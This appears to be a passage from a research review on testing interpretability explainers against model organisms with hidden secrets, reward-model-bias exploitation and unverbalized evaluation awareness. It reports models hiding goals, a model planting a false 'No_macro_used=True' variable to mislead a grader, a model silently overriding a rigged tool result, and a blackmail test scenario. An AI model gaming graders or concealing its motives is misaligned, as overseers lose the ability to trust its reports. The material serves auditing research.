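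## Tests in which the hidden content is known

Researchers can't look up what an activation encodes, but they can plant something in a model and check whether an explainer finds it. They can train the model to keep a secret, or they can add a concept to its activations. If the training works, the model's replies won't reveal the secret, but the researchers can still grade the explainer because they know the answer. A model with a known property trained into it on purpose is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

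In a well-designed test, neither the prompt nor the explainer's training contains the secret. The explainer still has to do better than someone who tries to extract the secret by prompting the model, because models often reveal it that way. Researchers also have to check for false positives, because an explainer that mentions the moon in every description will look accurate on a model whose secret word is "moon".

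### Secret-keeping models

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping model that other researchers had built in 2025. Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B play the guessing game Taboo, each giving hints about one secret word without saying it. Other copies of Gemma answer as if every user had the same gender, while denying that they know the user's gender. A version of Llama-3.3-70B follows instructions written in base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, without revealing them.

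The test prompts asked for the secret outright, and the models gave harmless replies. The oracle received activations from the whole prompt, along with one direct question. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation method. On the encoded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also beat the earlier activation methods on the gender task. Prompting was more competitive than those methods, and on one of the three tasks, having the model complete a message that began "The secret is..." worked at least as well as the oracle.

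The result on encoded instructions is weaker evidence than the other two. Anyone who recognizes base64 can decode the instructions, so an oracle could succeed by recovering the encoded text. Karvonen and colleagues overlook this when they say that nobody could recover any of these secrets from the prompt alone. The Taboo words don't appear in the prompt in any form, so an oracle can't recover them that way.

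*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows that oracles can have blind spots for concepts trained into their own base model, so training the oracle on the secret-keeping model itself is not necessarily better.

### How often an explainer names the wrong secret

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a good control for false positives. The researchers ran a Taboo model and its original version on the same neutral prompts, subtracted one model's activations from the other's, and gave the difference to a natural language autoencoder. The subtraction removes most of what the two models share, including the prompt's content, and leaves what fine-tuning changed.

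They did this for 20 secret words on each of four original models, then counted how often the explanations for each Taboo model mentioned each of the 20 words. A mention of the model's own word is a hit, and a mention of any of the other 19 is a false positive. They counted a word as mentioned if it appeared in any of four explanations of the same vector.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoder mentioned "book" in 40% of cases where the secret was a different word. Its apparent success on the "book" model is therefore only weak evidence that it can read that model. "Song" had the same problem to a lesser extent. The autoencoder rarely mentioned other wrong words, so for most of the secrets, a correct answer is real evidence that it can read the model.

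The researchers then trained the autoencoder further on six of the Taboo models and a set of word analogies, with a bonus for naming the right word. They tested it on seven other Taboo models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average hit rate rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the rates for most wrong words stayed below 2%. However, the new version began to output "snow" incorrectly, in up to 12.6% of cases for one model with a different hidden word. For Gemma-3-12B, the average hit rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

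Without counting false positives, we couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had learned to read the differences or just to mention more nouns. Another training run used a smaller bonus, and nearly all its explanations came to contain words such as "hint" or "secret", apparently whatever the input. Every model in the test was hiding a word, so a looser grader that looked for signs of concealment would have given this version almost full marks.

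### Planted concepts and preferences

Huang and colleagues ran one test that didn't need a secret-keeping model. They added a concept to the subject model's activations on "Hi," and their decoder was better than the subject model at naming it. The encoder also picks its list of concepts without seeing the question, so a leading question can't put "oceans" on the list, although it can still influence how the decoder interprets the list. Their test with prime numbers and a secret shortcut is less strict than the "Hi" test because the planted hint was in the user's message.

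The sycophancy test in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* also planted something in the prompt, in this case the user's preference. The hidden content was the effect of that preference, which changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a moral dilemma but did not appear in the model's written reasoning. The oracle mostly failed to detect this influence, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.60.

A linear probe reached 0.77, but the researchers measured this on the same examples they had used to train it, so the score is weak evidence that the oracle missed information in the activations. A probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can fit accidental patterns in a small set of examples. Its score on new dilemmas could be much lower, as happened to the linear probe in Ivanova and colleagues' related test. The oracle's AUC of 0.83 in Bauer and colleagues' sycophancy test is better evidence that activations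 contain such information.

### Finding a hidden motive

In all these tests, the researchers knew what kind of secret to ask about, which an auditor usually doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried natural language autoencoders in an auditing game, in which an AI agent investigates a model to work out what is wrong with it.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit reward models, which are models that score replies during training. Its pretraining text included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

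The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Noticing chocolate in the recipes wasn't enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on generic text that didn't include the documents about the study.

Agents with the autoencoder found the motive in 12% of runs without access to the target's training data, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Agents almost never succeeded by conversation alone or with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a learned dictionary of concepts. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found explanations that described the chocolate as a known reward model bias. Even a 12% success rate is useful because, if runs are independent, 20 of them would include at least one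 success about 92% of the time. The auditor would still have to identify the correct report.

Text search did better when the right text was available. Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the documents about the study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no benefit. Agents that could also search data from later training mostly looked there and did worse, but the autoencoder helped them. It mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

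The autoencoder may have made that connection itself. It started as a copy of the target, with everything the target had learned about the invented study. It could have read only "chocolate in a recipe" from an activation and supplied the link to reward models from its own weights. This matters if we want to know what the activation contained, though it may not matter to an auditor, because the knowledge originally came from the target.

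Some evidence suggests that the activation affected the explanations. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If they started from the same weights, they had the same knowledge, so the layer must have caused the difference. Starting an autoencoder from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct test. If it still mentioned reward model biases, it would have to be reading them from the activations.

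The grading may also have favored the autoencoder slightly. In an earlier version of the game, graders gave little credit to reports based on the model's internals, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a rule that credits such evidence. An agent limited to conversation can't provide that evidence, although it could still win by getting the model to name the study.

### Tests on a model without a trained secret

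Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built three tests for Qwen3-8B that require no secret-keeping training.

The latent knowledge test covers facts that Qwen seems to recognize but doesn't report well. Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts, excerpts from old books and English essays by Asian and other students. The hidden facts were the blogger's age group, the period when the book was written and the student's native language. They removed texts that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen for each fact in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read the autoencoder's descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text.

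This is a real information gain for Qwen, but a better reader would gain less, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The autoencoder's training may also account for part of the gain. Its warm start used descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and these could have taught it to mention clues that a chat model normally leaves out. Training another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of descriptions directly from the text would show how much the training contributed.

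The second test concerns whether a misleading hint caused a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then a final question in which it marked a wrong one. When Qwen got the final question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again. A correct answer this time meant the hint had misled Qwen, and the same wrong answer meant the hint had made no difference. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge then read a description of the activation at the last square and estimated the probability that the hint had misled Qwen.

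Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the autoencoder's design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. The probes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* detected whether a hint had changed an answer, which suggests at least some activations contain this information. But those probes read activations from other models, just before the answer. A probe on Qwen's activations at the square would show whether the autoencoder is missing something there.

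For the third test, on fabrication, Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 clerical tasks that Qwen couldn't complete, such as looking up an identifier when the necessary information was missing. They kept the tasks in which Qwen reliably invented the missing value without admitting it. The judge looked for descriptions suggesting that the value was fake, such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without fabrication met this standard, so a positive result is informative.

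This doesn't necessarily show that Qwen knew it was being untruthful. A person who read the whole transcript could see that Qwen had no source for the value, and the autoencoder might have recovered the same evidence from the activation. The results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare autoencoders.

The best way to read the activations depended on what was hidden. For fabrication, any token in the invented text was about equally likely to reveal the invention, so averaging activations over several tokens helped until the window extended past that text. For secret words, averaging made the results steadily worse, because the autoencoder mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and averaging diluted the signal from that position.

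### When longer training hurt

Bazzani and Mossing followed their scores through 500 training steps, using four versions of the autoencoder and three runs of each. Every score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the autoencoders kept getting better at naming secret words and concepts added to activations, but got worse at identifying a book's historical period. They also became less likely to mention a plausible method when Qwen answered a math problem without written reasoning. Scores for hints and the blogger's age stayed flat. Reconstruction improved throughout.

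Since an explanation has limited space, whatever helps reconstruction most could push out a fact that an auditor would want. Quoting the input helps reconstruction. In a version that received activations from 12 consecutive positions, the longest passages copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 in the standard version. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the 12-position version's full explanations. An autoencoder can therefore improve its training score considerably through text inversion.

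Rewarding true statements also had a drawback. For the last 50 steps of some runs, Claude Opus 4.8 checked the explanations against the text and several sampled continuations, and rewarded accurate claims. The explanations' claims about the text became more accurate, but the autoencoder got worse at reporting concepts that researchers had added to activations. We might expect this, because an added concept has no support in the text. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

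### The objection from fine-tuning traces

The main objection to secret-keeping models is that their secrets may be unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 model organisms, including models with false beliefs, models trained on bad advice and Taboo players. The researchers ran each organism and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average differences still revealed its subject.

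Minder and colleagues gave these differences to an AI agent in two forms: the words they correspond to, and the text the organism wrote when the researchers added them to its activations. With these and five chances to query the models, the agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of organisms. An agent that could only query the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 chances. The first agent didn't need a trained explainer, so an oracle's success on the same organisms may mostly show that the secret was easy to find.

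They think the cause is overfitting. When every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation along the average difference with its value in the original model. This made the organisms they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three kinds of model also became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the difference came from overfitting.

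Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces. When the mix contained equal amounts of unrelated text and original data, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5 in any setting. But the organisms also learned their false beliefs less well, especially the one based on Llama. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after broad chat training, which suggests that success on narrowly fine-tuned organisms may not carry over to ordinary models.

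Karvonen and colleagues anticipated this problem and made general chat data 90% of the fine-tuning data for their Taboo and gender models. The oracle still did better than the earlier activation methods. This makes it less likely that a crude trace explains the whole result, but doesn't rule that out.

One reason to remain concerned comes from the October 2026 study of activation differences, in which the Taboo models' secret was usually easiest to read before the user's message began. Activations at that point don't depend on what the user goes on to ask, so the explainer was reading a permanent feature of the model rather than a thought about the current request. The researchers see this as an advantage for auditing, since nobody has to find the right prompt, but it limits what we can learn from the test about passing thoughts.

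The same study compared explainers with Minder and colleagues' simpler method on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, the simpler method scored 3.55, an activation oracle 3.18 and the autoencoder 2.67. An agent that only queried the models scored 1.80. All three activation methods found something that a few queries didn't, but the trained explainers had no overall advantage over the simpler method, which required no training.

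The objection doesn't apply to the sycophancy test or Bazzani and Mossing's three tests, which used models without a trained secret. In these tests, explainers helped Qwen identify facts about a writer but were much less successful at detecting that a preference or hint had influenced an answer.

### A hidden state that changes with the prompt

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built an organism whose hidden content changes from one prompt to the next. Evaluation awareness means recognizing that a prompt is a test. A model might behave better when it thinks someone is testing it, and it might not mention its suspicion.

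Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing fictional models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of evaluations and of the sign from the model's written reasoning, but kept the sign in its answers. The sign therefore provides a label for each prompt, showing whether the model believed it was being evaluated, which an ordinary secret-keeping model can't provide.

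This largely answers the objection about permanent traces, because a trace present for every prompt can't help an explainer distinguish prompts that lead to the sign from those that don't. Donnelly and colleagues also built all their tools on the original Qwen, so the tools had never learned what the sign meant. The table shows how well each tool predicted the sign from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reasoning. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

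| Prompts | Activation oracle | Same model without oracle training | Best linear probe | Jacobian Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.562 | 0.431 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.716 | 0.196 | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (awareness tests) | 0.702 | 0.294 | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (awareness tests) | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.362 | 0.661 | 0.717 |

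The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. It had the highest median score, but no tool worked reliably on all four sets. The BBH scores are hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

The gap between the oracle's 0.632 and the untrained model's 0.362 overstates the value of oracle training. An AUC of 0.196 means the untrained model's answers were informative but reversed, and swapping them would have given 0.804. The comparison also used whichever of 18 ways of asking and scoring worked best for the oracle. When Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of the 18 for the untrained model as well, the untrained model reached 0.580.

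These weak results are consistent with permanent traces having made earlier tests too easy, but other explanations are possible. The model may not recognize a test until partway through its reasoning, after the point where the tools did best. The organism is also still a product of narrow fine-tuning, on roughly 90 million tokens about one behavior. This may have changed how it represents evaluations, so that tools built on the original Qwen no longer match its representations.

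The sign is an imperfect label, too, because the model may recognize a test without producing the sign. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. The original Qwen had mentioned the possibility of a test in about 14% of its reasoning on those requests. The organism apparently responds more to the format of a test than to suspicions about why someone is asking. It also responds to system prompts. One announcing an evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, and one denying it brought the rate below 1% on every set where the researchers tried it. But on two sets of tasks in which the model acts as an agent, the sign appeared in only 6.3% and 0.4% of answers even when the system prompt announced an evaluation.

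## Unspoken reasoning that cannot be checked directly

While auditing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers found a training transcript in which the model had to complete a task without macros. The model used one anyway and put a variable called "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written output never explained the variable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations from a natural language autoencoder described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader.

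Someone reading the script might suspect the same thing, since the variable is plainly false. In other cases, a reader has less evidence. Bazzani and Mossing mention that researchers used autoencoders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Nobody planted these thoughts, so there is no label to compare the explanations with. The reconstruction score can't replace a label, because *How robust are natural language autoencoders* showed that an autoencoder can score well while nearly all its statements are implausible.

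Researchers can still test such a report. If the thought is real, it should appear more often in some situations than in others, and changing it should change what the model does.

### Changing how much a prompt looks like a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

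Because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what Opus believed, they changed conditions that should make it more or less suspicious and checked whether the explanations changed too. For each transcript, they explained the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. A grader model checked these explanations for references to an evaluation, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one explanation contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

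They first compared 16 evaluations with real use. In a control set of 50 internal coding sessions, the method flagged two, or 4%, which they took as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Opus never said it suspected a test. Anthropic reports measured awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

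Two sessions out of 50 give only a rough estimate of the noise floor. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so a score just above 5% is weak evidence by itself. The contrast between 26% and under 1% is much stronger evidence.

The second manipulation was steering. The researchers took the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracted those for a matched control prompt. Adding the resulting vectors to Opus's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them lowered it. This happened even on sets of exam questions where Opus never mentioned a test.

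For the third, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The system prompts were unchanged, so some artificial cues may have remained.

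### Why the percentages are only relative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise against reading these figures as Opus's confidence that it is being tested. The number of tokens they sampled was arbitrary, and it strongly affects the result, because the chance of at least one mention grows with the number of explanations. If the explanations were independent, a score of 26% would correspond to a mention in about 0.6% of them. With 500 tokens instead of 50, the same rate would flag 95% of transcripts, and the noise floor would rise from 4% to about 34%. Explanations from one transcript aren't independent, but the example shows why the scores are useful mainly for comparing conditions measured in the same way.

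The blackmail test also shows that the method can miss suspicions. It was the only evaluation on which Opus stated its suspicion more than 5% of the time, yet measured awareness was lower than stated awareness. One reason is that the statement takes up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If it took up 1% of the response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time.

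But bad luck in sampling doesn't fully explain the miss, because the explanations at tokens right next to the statement didn't express awareness either. The explainer can miss a suspicion even as the model writes it down, so a low score is weak evidence that a model takes a scenario to be real.

### Recognizing test-like text

An explainer that only recognized test-like text could produce many of the same results. The explanations that counted as aware included "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). Anyone familiar with these benchmarks could write such descriptions after reading the prompt, and the explainer may well be familiar with them because it started as a copy of Opus.

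The activation might encode only the format, and the explainer might add the name of the benchmark. Or Opus might recognize a benchmark question without inferring that it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld argue that the three manipulations show that some state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but not that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that encoded artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way.

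The realism edits can't settle this, because they change the text. Steering doesn't change the prompt, but the researchers added a vector about testing at every layer, including the one the explainer reads. An explainer that can name an added concept would mention testing more often regardless of what Opus believed. Subtracting the vector is more informative, since it can lower the score only by removing or masking something the explainer was already detecting, though what it detected could still be a representation of the format.

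One control set provides some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. It consisted of real user traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, which can resemble a safety test in subject matter. Measured awareness was low there too, so the explainer wasn't just treating every alarming conversation as a test. However, this control doesn't show whether the explainer was responding to the format of exam questions.

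*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls confusing benchmark artifacts with real recognition a central concern in this area. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested for this confusion using linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats, which differ in both purpose and format. Devbunova separated purpose from format by having a language model rewrite chat prompts as benchmark questions and by adding conversational prompts from a test dataset. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations.

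| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Ordinary chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary chats | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual kind of probe had learned the format. Rewriting chats in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it.

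The probe trained on all four kinds did much better, but that doesn't show it had found evaluation awareness. The conversational test prompts were opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset, and an opening line contains little to suggest that the model is being tested. The probe might have learned to recognize that dataset and the style of the model that rewrote the chats.

Researchers could run the same control on an explainer by putting real user requests into benchmark format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited prompts only in the other direction. If the explainer still described the reformatted requests as ordinary use, it would be responding to more than format. If it described them as tests, the result would be ambiguous, because the format might also have led Opus to misclassify them as tests, in which case the explainer would be describing Opus's reasoning accurately.

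### Editing an explanation to change the output

Interventions test whether the reported content affects the model's behavior. In the rhyming example, Opus 4.6 is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The explanations mention a rabbit at the line break, before Opus has written any of the next line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one of these explanations, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They gave the original explanation $z$ and the edited one $z'$ to the reconstructor (AR), and used the difference between the two vectors to steer Opus:

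$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z') - \text{AR}(z), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is Opus's activation at the line break and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The researchers steered only at that token.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, but fewer than 80% of the lines ended with either word. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit apparently didn't give Opus a complete new plan.

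Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when the autoencoder read the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. The edit may therefore have failed on Opus because the autoencoder was reading the wrong layer. It may also have failed because the plan is spread over several tokens or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

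Even a perfect success rate would not show that Opus had planned a rhyme. The edited explanation contains the word "mouse", so the vector might make Opus more likely to write "mouse" even if it had no such plan.

The reward experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus always gave an odd number without the code, but with it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The explanations described even numbers as rewarded and suggested that Opus suspected an alignment test.

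This time the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations. They averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations and added the average at one token of the system prompt, where the reward seemed to be strongly represented. Odd answers became much more common, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. Opus still answered with a number every time.

This is stronger evidence because the edit doesn't name the new output. Changing "reward" to "penalty" favors odd numbers only if the model combines the change with the rest of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief Opus held before it chose a number.

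Šekrst and Geld question whether this state is a belief. It could also be a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward one kind of answer, and either could respond to the same steering.

Opus gives odd numbers when there is no reward, so a vector that only weakened its representation of the reward would also make it give odd numbers again. A random vector is a poor control for this because it wouldn't target that representation. A better test would start with a system prompt that rewards odd numbers, in agreement with the user, and change "reward" to "penalty" there. If Opus then gave even numbers, it would be acting on a penalty and not just on a weakened representation of the reward.

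Neither experiment shows that the original explanation was needed to find the vector. Researchers could test this by making the same word changes in an explanation of unrelated text and steering with the resulting difference. If that worked equally well, successful steering would show that the reconstructor can turn words into useful vectors, but would be little evidence that the explainer had read this activation correctly.

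The reward result is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the code greatly changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the behavior didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Comparing the explanation with other evidence

Another way to test an explanation is to look for support from a different method. Šekrst and Geld argue that such a check must be able to refute the explanation, and that the explainer must not have been able to adapt to the check during training.

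The misreported tool result case nearly meets this standard. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much a model's internal features contribute to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus read the problem. When Opus wrote its answer, it drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the one it had calculated. The graph could have shown something else, so the agreement is evidence.

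The graph supports only part of the explanations. They also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers think this means Opus noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. That is reasonable given the timing, but a graph about the last digits of a number can't test it. An auditor would probably care more about the possible deception than about the arithmetic.

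Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trust a claim more if it recurs in the explanations of several tokens. They found that recurring claims about the text were more likely to be true. This may not carry over to claims about reasoning, since an explainer that tends to mention deception could repeat the same mistake at every token.

In the language-switching case, the supporting evidence came from training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, the explanations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language Opus switched to well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

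The explanations suggested that Opus was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples.

The discovery made the explanations useful whether or not they were right about Opus's view of the user. It doesn't confirm that Opus held that view, because a model could learn from the same data to answer certain prompts in Russian without representing anyone's nationality. Counting mentions of "Russian" doesn't show whether the explanations reflect a belief about the user or only predict the reply's language, which running the model would have revealed.

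The evidence is weakest for the decoder's explanation that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses harmful requests because of legal liability. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" Self-interest was therefore one of the two possible answers in the question.

Huang and colleagues count the matching legal concept as independent evidence because a separate process wrote the concept descriptions. But the decoder reads only the active concepts, so if a legal one is among them, we would expect the decoder to mention the law, whatever caused the refusal. Huang and colleagues describe such applications as speculative. Useful controls would be to count how often the concept is active for harmless requests with similar wording, and to suppress it and see whether Llama refuses less often, much as earlier researchers did with the date-related neurons.

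### Asking the model instead

In all these cases, someone could have asked the model a follow-up question. Llama usually answers that it refuses out of concern for the user's safety, which conflicts with the decoder's answer. Neither answer is clearly more trustworthy, because Llama's might be an acceptable reason instead of the real one, and the decoder's might be based on the subject of the request.

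In the arithmetic and language cases, a follow-up question might have produced the right hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess both causes from a description of the behavior alone, as it could with the planned rhyme. The explanations therefore suggested only ideas that a capable model would probably have thought of anyway. But guessing a cause doesn't establish it, and the stronger evidence in these cases came from the attribution graph and the training data.

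The obvious way to check for evaluation awareness is to ask, "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the answer might track Opus's suspicions, but they prefer to read activations for two reasons.

One problem with asking the model a follow-up question is that it gives the model a chance to think again. The model can reread the whole transcript and combine clues that it hadn't put together while responding, so a "yes" might be a new conclusion. The explainer receives a single activation, which should leave it less able to add inferences. Work on self-prediction suggests that this concern about follow-up questions is justified. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict their own behavior, both came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the transcript. Answers of that quality therefore don't require any memory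 of an earlier state.

The explainer can still draw its own conclusions, and it could easily infer a test from an exam question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this advantage over a follow-up question speculative.

Their other reason is that a deceptive model could lie when asked, whereas training rewards the explainer for describing the activation as fully as possible, including anything the subject model would hide. The auditing game provides some support for this, since the explanations sometimes revealed a motive that the model had learned to conceal.

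Šekrst and Geld reply that an honest report can still be wrong, since people often give sincere but mistaken reasons for their decisions. Reports are also hardest to confirm by other means when they concern a hidden goal or strategic deception, where there may be no rigged tool or faulty training data to find.
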